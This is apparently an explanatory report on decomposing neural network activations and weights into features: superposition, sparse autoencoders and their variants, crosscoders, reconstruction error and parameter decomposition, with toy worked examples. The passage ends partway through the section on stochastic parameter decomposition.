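# Decomposing neural networks into features to explain their outputs: methods, results and reliability

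## Neurons, features and what counts as explaining an output

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. The network turns an input into an output, such as the next word of a text or a label for a picture, through a series of layers that multiply and add numbers. Anyone with access to the network can look at every number along the way, but a single number usually means little. Feature decomposition, a family of methods in the field of mechanistic interpretability, rewrites these numbers as a sum of parts people can name. Researchers can then ask which parts produced a given output.

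### From text to an output

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream. This is a running sum, one for each token position, that begins as the token's own vector. Every layer reads from it and adds to it twice:

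stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions, for example from a word near the start of a sentence to a word near its end. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the vector at the current position.

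The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It compares the stream with many stored patterns and passes each result through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the values of the block's neurons. The block then multiplies each neuron's value n by that neuron's output vector w and adds up the results, giving n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ and so on.

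After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the last matrix is linear, each score is also a sum, with one term for every attention head and MLP block (leaving aside a rescaling step). Those terms measure only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may matter mostly through its effect on a neuron in layer 10, which the head's direct term doesn't include.

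Here, an activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as the residual stream at one token or the values of all the neurons in one block. Explaining an output means naming parts of the activations and showing how they led to that output.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Neurons are the obvious parts to try first because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. This makes a meaningful property of the input more likely to line up with a single neuron, though it does not guarantee it. The residual stream is different. One could rotate all of it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

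In image networks this sometimes works well. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers tested these neurons on artificial curves. They also rotated real images and saw one neuron stop responding as the next started. When they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, it behaved much like the learned one. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to activate it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another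 with five meanings, the single weight connecting them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Individual neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One author rated neurons and the units learned by a decomposition, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it, while the median learned unit scored 12. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The ratings came from a single author and covered only 162 units, but an automated test with a language model also favoured the learned units.

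In a larger study the same year, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the older model GPT-2, then scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The low scores may partly reflect GPT-4's limitations, since people wrote better descriptions. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident descriptions, and little or no evidence that the described concepts affected the model's behaviour through those neurons.

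### The superposition hypothesis

Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no neuron devoted to cars, and the information is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons for other work, since a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they seldom appear in the same place.

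In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the observation into a general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A direction here is a fixed combination of neurons, and an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If there are more directions than neurons, most neurons must take part in several features, so they will look polysemantic when studied individually.

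This is geometrically possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. These directions overlap slightly, so an active feature produces a faint false signal along every direction that overlaps with its own, an effect called interference. When only a few features are active at once, the false signals stay small and a non-linear function can filter them out, but when many are active, the signals add up and make the activation ambiguous. The hypothesis therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one feature is absent from most inputs.

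To see whether training would produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of artificial features, each of them zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

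where b is a learned offset. Training penalises errors on some features more than on others. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser it began to represent more than 5, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. A version without the ReLU never did this.

An even smaller example has five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and a negative reading on the other two features. A small negative offset followed by ReLU sets all four readings to zero.

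So superposition does happen in at least one kind of network, but that doesn't show that it accounts for polysemantic neurons in large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bricken and colleagues showed that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron, and each input has one of four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and in 2026 researchers were again disputing how much of the polysemanticity in language models it explains.

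Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the third, though they admitted it is slightly circular, because the first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" and the second excludes properties that a network has discovered and people have not. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network is presumed to represent and use as one unit. This is a presumption because no one has a list of a language model's true features to compare with.

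### Where decomposition came from

Activations can be decomposed by matrix factorisation, a technique older than the problem of explaining neural networks. It approximates a table of activations, one per row, as the product of two tables, one listing a set of directions and the other recording how much of each direction every activation contains. Familiar versions such as principal component analysis yield at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real. Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, allows more directions than dimensions but requires each activation to use only a few. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the idea in the 1990s as an account of how the visual cortex encodes images.

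In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed treating features, and the circuits of weights that connect them, as the basic objects of study. A year later, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. The toy models of 2022 gave researchers reason to expect that a sparse dictionary was the right thing to look for. Within months, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, among others, published interim reports on the sparse autoencoder, a simple technique in which a small network learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and found the learned units easier to interpret, on average, than neurons or the results of other factorisations. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a decomposition of 512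 neurons into 4,096 learned units.

The team had first tried to train language models without superposition, but gave up because the neurons stayed polysemantic. They also had reason to avoid the more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, which might extract structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access. Such a feature could be a real pattern in the data but have nothing to do with how the network reaches its output.

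### Four claims about a feature

That worry is part of a wider confusion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and separates four claims that people often treat as one when they say that a method "found a feature". The table applies these claims to a feature for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative.

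| Claim | What it means for a sentiment feature | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The method found the unit that the network really has for sentiment | Comparison with the true features, where someone knows them |
| Semantic interpretability | The description "positive text" predicts when the unit is active | Unseen examples, including hard ones such as "not bad" |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The network uses the unit when it judges a review | Interventions on the unit, with checks for other routes to the same answer |
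| Behavioural utility | The unit helps with a task, such as classifying reviews | Comparison with a simpler method that has the same information |

Sentiment is a good example because several groups have studied it, and the results differ from claim to claim. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a single sentiment direction in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models. Five methods gave similar directions, which suggests one underlying feature, but this agreement can't prove that they found the model's real feature, because there is no known correct answer to check against. Describing the direction as sentiment also held up fairly well. At the extremes of the direction, GPT-4's judgement of whether a word was positive or negative agreed with the direction 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. There is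 also good evidence that a Pythia model used the direction to classify film reviews. Removing it eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone, where the model had evidently gathered the sentiment of the preceding words.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a different pattern in two small Qwen2.5 models. They derived eight directions from texts with emotion labels such as joy and anger. A simple classifier given only the eight resulting scores could tell positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy, so the directions contain sentiment information. Yet removing them lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions, matched for the size of the disturbance. On film reviews the extra loss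 was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Classifiers that used the directions to correct the models' answers on 20,000 Amazon reviews also did not consistently beat classifiers that used only the gap between the models' own scores for "positive" and "negative".

A network may use a feature even if removing it causes only a small loss, because the same information can reach the output by another route. A large loss can also mislead. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a sentiment axis from three language models lowered accuracy by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88. But this was the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the intact activations of the same layer. The drop shows that the classifier relied on the axis, but not that the language model did. The random directions also had the same length as the axis,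 but removing them may still have changed the activations by a different amount, a mismatch that Khan and colleagues corrected for.

Even where the true features are known, a learned direction can match one of them without having any causal effect. In one such controlled setting, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) counted a feature as recovered if a learned direction lay close enough to the true one. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder, 9% of the recovered features were causally inert because the matching unit never became active when the feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, the share was as high as 77%.

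A feature's usefulness can depend on things that have little to do with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B in which the same intervention raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another.

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted and still lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a three-number example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a model has the activation (2, 0, 1) for a positive review and (0, 0, 0) for a negative one, and its output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The output is then 1 for the positive review and 0 for the negative one, entirely because of the third number. The first number also tracks sentiment, but later parts of the model don't use it. The second could affect the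 output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher proposes that sentiment lies along the direction (1, 1, 0), and tests this by copying the positive review's component along that direction into the negative review. The activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as if the review were positive. The test succeeds even though the third number, which carries sentiment in the unaltered model, has not changed. The edit transferred a signal from a number the model ignores to one the model normally leaves at zero. Copying the first and second numbers separately would reveal the mistake, since neither changes the output by itself.

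## How sparse autoencoders split activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Each learned unit, or latent, has its own direction, and the latent's value is the weight of that direction in the sum. Training needs no labels, and researchers don't specify which features to look for. They name a latent after training, by examining the text that activates it.

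### The algorithm

The first step is to run a large amount of text through the language model and save the activations from one place in it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, saved five million activations, each a vector of 768 numbers, from the middle of GPT-2 while it processed Wikipedia articles. The language model stays fixed from then on.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of latent values z:

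z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. Multiplying a row by x measures how well the activation matches that latent's pattern, b_enc adds a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 had 3,072 latents, four times the number of entries in the activation. In a trained SAE, most latents are zero on any one input, and L0 is the number of nonzero latents.

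The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the dictionary direction dᵢ for latent i. If only latents 5 and 80 are active, the reconstruction x̂ is z₅d₅ + z₈₀d₈₀ plus a fixed offset.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the saved activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

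The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The researchers also keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving the latent values and doubling the lengths of the directions.

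Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE of this size could copy every activation perfectly and find no features. It would need only 1,536 latents, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each of the activation's 768 numbers. The penalty discourages this solution because about 768 latents would be active on every input. The objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstructions but doesn't measure whether the latents match the network's real features, so, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, doing well on it doesn't show that an SAE has recovered them.

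The last step is to find out what each latent responds to. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes two common methods. One is to collect the passages of text on which the latent has its highest values. The other is to multiply the latent's direction by the language model's final matrix to find the tokens whose scores the direction raises. For a latent active in a passage about cooking starch, these tokens include "Food" and "Foods", but also "consumer" and "product".

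Since nobody can examine a large dictionary by hand, a language model usually writes the descriptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, gave GPT-5-mini the 16 passages that most activated each of the 36,864 latents in an SAE for the small model SmolLM2. One latent responds to the names of keyboard keys such as Ctrl, Alt and Delete. But a latent can evidently be as polysemantic as a neuron, since another responds to the file extension "yml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". GPT-5-mini grouped these together as short label-like tokens.

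### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what the encoder gets right and wrong. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the network stores three features in them, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose too that an SAE has found these directions, uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and has offsets of zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5.

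| Features present | Activation | Readings before ReLU | Latent values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

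With one feature present, the code is clean. The other two latents get negative readings, ReLU removes them, and the reconstruction is exact.

When features 1 and 2 are both present, their sum is the opposite of d₃. The correct two latents activate, but at half the values they should have, because each feature subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. The reconstruction therefore points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. If feature 2 is much weaker than feature 1, its latent stays inactive. When all three features are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

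Better encoder weights would not solve this. For latent 1 to equal 1 whether or not another feature accompanies feature 1, its encoder row would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃. In a plane, only a row of zeros is perpendicular to both.

The errors matter little if features are rare. If each of the three appears independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each appears on half of inputs, that share is about 57%. An SAE therefore depends on features being rare, as superposition does. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can overlap far less than these three do, but many more features may be present at once.

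### What the later designs repair

The halved values in the example come from interference between features. The L1 penalty, which is there to limit how many latents are active, also shrinks the values of the active ones, even when there is no interference. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1 and its latent has the value z, then with λ = 0.2 the squared error is (1 − z)² and the penalty is 0.2z. The total is 0.20 at the correct value of 1 but reaches its minimum of 0.19 at 0.9, so training settles on 0.9.

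ReLU adds to the problem. To zero out false readings of up to 0.3, an encoder has to subtract 0.3 from every reading, which also reduces a correct reading of 1 to 0.7. Two designs avoid this by determining which latents are active separately from how large their values are. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to select latents and another to set their values, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero and readings above it pass through unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.3, a reading of 1 stays 1.

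Google's interpretability team used JumpReLU for a large public set of SAEs, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. The team replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0, so the penalty for an active latent is the same whether its value is 0.4 or 4. Training relies on the effects of tiny changes, but a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so the team used an approximate gradient. They also made the penalty grow with the distance from a chosen L0, and added a second penalty for latents that are active too often. With a strong version of the second penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

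A TopK SAE doesn't use the penalty. It keeps the K largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so researchers know L0 in advance. Delisle and Tan used K = 64. The disadvantage is that a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK instead applies the limit across a whole batch. With K = 64 and 4,096 activations in the batch, it keeps the 262,144 largest values, so some tokens get more than 64 latents and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that the code for one token doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

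Some latents may never activate on any input, so ordinary training cannot improve them. These dead latents waste part of the dictionary. The Qwen Team (2026) added a training term to reduce their number and reports in *Qwen-Scope* that almost all of its SAEs finished with very few.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a different fault, which is that the pressure to use few latents favours narrow ones. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give the example of a latent for words starting with S that ends up covering only the short ones. This is called absorption, because more specific latents take over some of the cases a general one would cover. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. For example, the dictionaries might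 be the first thousand latents, the first four thousand and all sixteen thousand, with training reducing all three reconstruction errors together. Since the smallest dictionary has to handle every input, training favours more general latents in it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that this reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares how well several SAE designs reconstruct the activations of the small model Pythia-160M when each has about 32 latents active. A ReLU SAE reproduced 84% of the variation in the activations. Among the newer designs, TopK reproduced 90%, BatchTopK 91% and Matryoshka 90%. These three are too close to rank, given how much the results varied between training runs.

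A matching-pursuit SAE reached 96%. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what is left, rather than calculating all its latents in one pass. In the three-direction example, with features 1 and 2 present, the first two passes give latent values of 0.5 and 0.75, and further passes bring both closer to the correct value of 1. So part of the shrinkage in an ordinary SAE comes from its simple encoder. But more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better dictionary, since the matching-pursuit dictionary contained 874 duplicate latents, compared with 15 for TopK.

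### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE decomposes the activations of one layer. But the residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that appears in layer 5 may still be there in layer 20. Separate SAEs for the two layers would each learn a latent for it, and nothing would link the two latents. A network may also build up a feature over several layers, and an SAE for any one of those layers would then capture only part of it.

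A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. For two layers, A and B, it calculates

z = ReLU(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

and then rebuilds each layer from the same latent values:

x̂_A = D_A z + b_A and x̂_B = D_B z + b_B

Each latent has one value but two directions, one per layer. Training reduces both reconstruction errors together. The same idea extends to transcoders, sparse networks that approximate what an MLP block computes.

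The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues let each latent read from only one layer and reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Otherwise a latent could, for example, use information from layer 20 to reconstruct layer 10, which the model itself never does. Training crosscoders takes a lot of compute, so the team started from the latents of ordinary SAEs, leaving out those in later layers that seemed to duplicate ones already chosen.

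A and B can also be two models, or two versions of one model, processing the same text. If a latent's direction has almost no length in A, the latent may represent something that only B has learned. This makes crosscoders attractive for finding what further training changed, but the results can depend heavily on how researchers set up the penalty. Delisle and Tan compared the language model Pythia-1.4B at training step 71,000 with the finished model. They counted a latent as exclusive to one version if the other version accounted for less than 10% of the combined length of its two directions. With a weak penalty and about 2,400 latents active per token, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to the earlier version. With a stronger penalty and 73 active latents, the figure was 0.1%, and with a TopK crosscoder it was zero.

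Another version of the penalty also produced no exclusive latents, because it pushes short directions towards zero much less than the first version does. Suppose a latent's two directions have lengths 1 and 0.1. The first version adds the lengths, so removing the short direction lowers the penalty from 1.1 to 1. The second treats the two directions as a single vector, whose length is about 1.005, so removing the short one lowers the penalty by only about 0.005. Exclusive latents may be useful clues, but their number doesn't measure how much two models differ.

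### Dictionary sizes

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of 4,096 latents to describe a model with a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4 the same year.

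Outside researchers could not inspect the internals of either model, so much of the later work has used public SAEs for models whose weights are also public. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most layers have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries of about a million. The target L0 ranges from 10 to 150, so even in the largest dictionaries an activation uses at most a few hundred latents, and usually far fewer.

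The Qwen Team's release of May 2026 covers all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, 50 or 100 of which can be active at once. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for three smaller Qwen3 models. Each dictionary they describe for Qwen3-1.7B has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the millions in the title come from adding dictionaries together. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so three dictionaries of 65,000 latents for each layer contain about 5.5 million latents in total. Many features probably appear several times among these latents, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information.

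### The reconstruction error

However large the dictionary, the reconstruction is never exact. The difference is the reconstruction error, e:

x = x̂ + e

An explanation in terms of latents covers the reconstruction x̂ and leaves out the error e. Explained variance is the usual measure of how much is left out. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the error's variance to the activations' variance. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1.

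Allowing more active latents increases the variance explained, but slowly. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs explained 54% of the variance with 20 active latents, 59% with 40, 64% with 80 and 70% with 160. Larger dictionaries also help. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan measured 63% with about 32,000 latents and 68% with four times as many, at nearly the same L0.

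They measured 51 public SAEs, and the table shows one from each of five collections. Its last column excludes the direction along which the activations vary most.

| Language model and layer | Latents | L0 | Variance explained | Without the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 82% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 68% | 68% |
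| Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, largest activations excluded | 65,536 | 100 | 72% | 72% |

The models, layers and L0 values differ between rows, and the GPT-2 figures are for activations rescaled to a standard size, so the rows are not a ranking of the collections. The last column matters because of what Delisle and Tan call massive activations. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have enormous values in a few positions of the residual stream. Attention heads attend to these tokens by default. These values are so large that most of the variance in the whole set of activations lies along one direction, and an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else.

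Delisle and Tan's own SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. One direction held 99.9% of the variance, and the SAE reproduced it almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance. Yet it failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance, where most of the information about the text must lie. That remainder is only about 0.11% of the total, so failing to explain a third of it lowered the overall score by only 0.04 percentage points. Removing the large direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the unexplained part of the remainder by about a third.

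Other teams drop massive activations from the training data, but an SAE trained this way can reconstruct them very badly. The Qwen Team trained its SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B with 50 active latents like this. On all tokens, the SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than using the average activation for every token would. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the largest values, the same SAE explained 76% of the variance.

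### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

Explained variance weights each part of an activation by its size, but a small part may affect the language model's output more than a large one. A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and run the model's remaining layers. The effect is usually measured by the increase in the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss increases by 0.1, the geometric mean of p falls by about 10%.

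Many papers convert the increase into a share of loss recovered. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives the formula:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H₀) / (H_clean − H₀)

Here H_clean is the loss of the intact model, H_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. For an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.989 with 87 latents active. Training on a hundredth as much data gave 0.984.

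Such figures make reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a model with an entire layer of the residual stream set to zero. This damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. As a hypothetical example, suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5 and the zeroed model has a loss of 12.5. A recovered share of 0.989 would then mean a loss of 2.61, and the correct next token would get about 10% less probability than in the intact model. The increase in loss is therefore more informative than the recovered share.

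The increase also doesn't follow explained variance closely. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the model's performance with the reconstruction in place. Performance was worse for SAEs in layers 2 to 4 than in the layers on either side, and worse for SAEs trained on attention output than for those trained on the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the reverse in Gemma 3, where residual-stream SAEs reduced performance the most. Their result is the expected one, because later layers read everything from the residual stream, while the output of one attention block is only an addition to it. The two teams recorded attention output at different points, before its final transformation in Gemma and after it in Qwen, and this difference may explain some of the disagreement.

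Leaving massive activations out of an SAE's training data can greatly increase the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Delisle and Tan trained one SAE on all of their GPT-2 activations and another without the very largest. The two reconstructed ordinary tokens almost equally well. When the reconstruction replaced the activation at every token, however, the model's loss was 4.11 with the first SAE and 5.32 with the second, which means the model gave the correct next token about 70% less probability with the second. Anyone who uses an SAE trained without these activations should leave them unchanged in the language model.

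Training can also aim directly to preserve the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their finished SAEs a little longer with an added loss term, which penalises the difference between the model's predictions with the original activation and with the reconstruction. This favours latents that affect the output over those that only account for a lot of variance.

Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the remaining error, so the error is not simply noise. In the three-direction example, for instance, when two features are present at full strength, the error is exactly half of the activation and consists entirely of the two features that the SAE underestimated.

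For this reason researchers who want to test a latent usually keep the error in place. If they change the latent values from z to z′ and feed the new reconstruction to the model, they also delete e, and any change in the output could be due to that. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference:

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the activation and the output are unchanged. That output still depends partly on the error, which no latent describes.

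## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A dictionary of activations lists the features present at each layer, but it doesn't identify the weights that turned the features at one layer into those at the next. A transcoder comes closer, since it imitates what an MLP block computes. But it is a separate and usually much wider network, which may reach the same result in a different way.

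Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights. It assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across neurons in several layers. If a researcher could subtract exactly those weights, the output should change on inputs that require the fact and stay the same on others.

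Braun and colleagues call such a set of weights a mechanism. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Otherwise, the components could produce the right outputs through computations the network never performs. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it involves few layers and directions, because otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

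### A toy network in five parts

Elhage and colleagues' pentagon model, with h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), is small enough to split by hand. Each column of W holds the weights for one feature, so the natural mechanisms are five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere, that add up to W.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and the offset b is −0.31 for every feature. The table shows what happens when the other four parts are fully on, fully off or at half strength.

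| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second row of W | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| Wᵀh, all parts on | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Wᵀh, parts 2–5 off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wᵀh, parts 2–5 at half strength | 1 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Output in all three cases | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

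No combination of the other parts changes the output, because the offset and ReLU remove whatever they contribute. Without part 1, every output is zero. A standard factorisation of W would give at most two parts.

APD did find them, and the columns it learned pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The method was also impractical because every component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to specify in advance how many components an input should need.

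### Rank-one pieces and random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix separately as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies u by the dot product of v with the incoming activation, so it reads along v and writes along u. In the toy model, v₁ picks out feature 1 and u₁ is the first column of W. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that spans several directions or layers is represented by a group of subcomponents.

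A second network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies every subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can end up anywhere between off and on. The network with these altered weights has to produce nearly the same output as the original.

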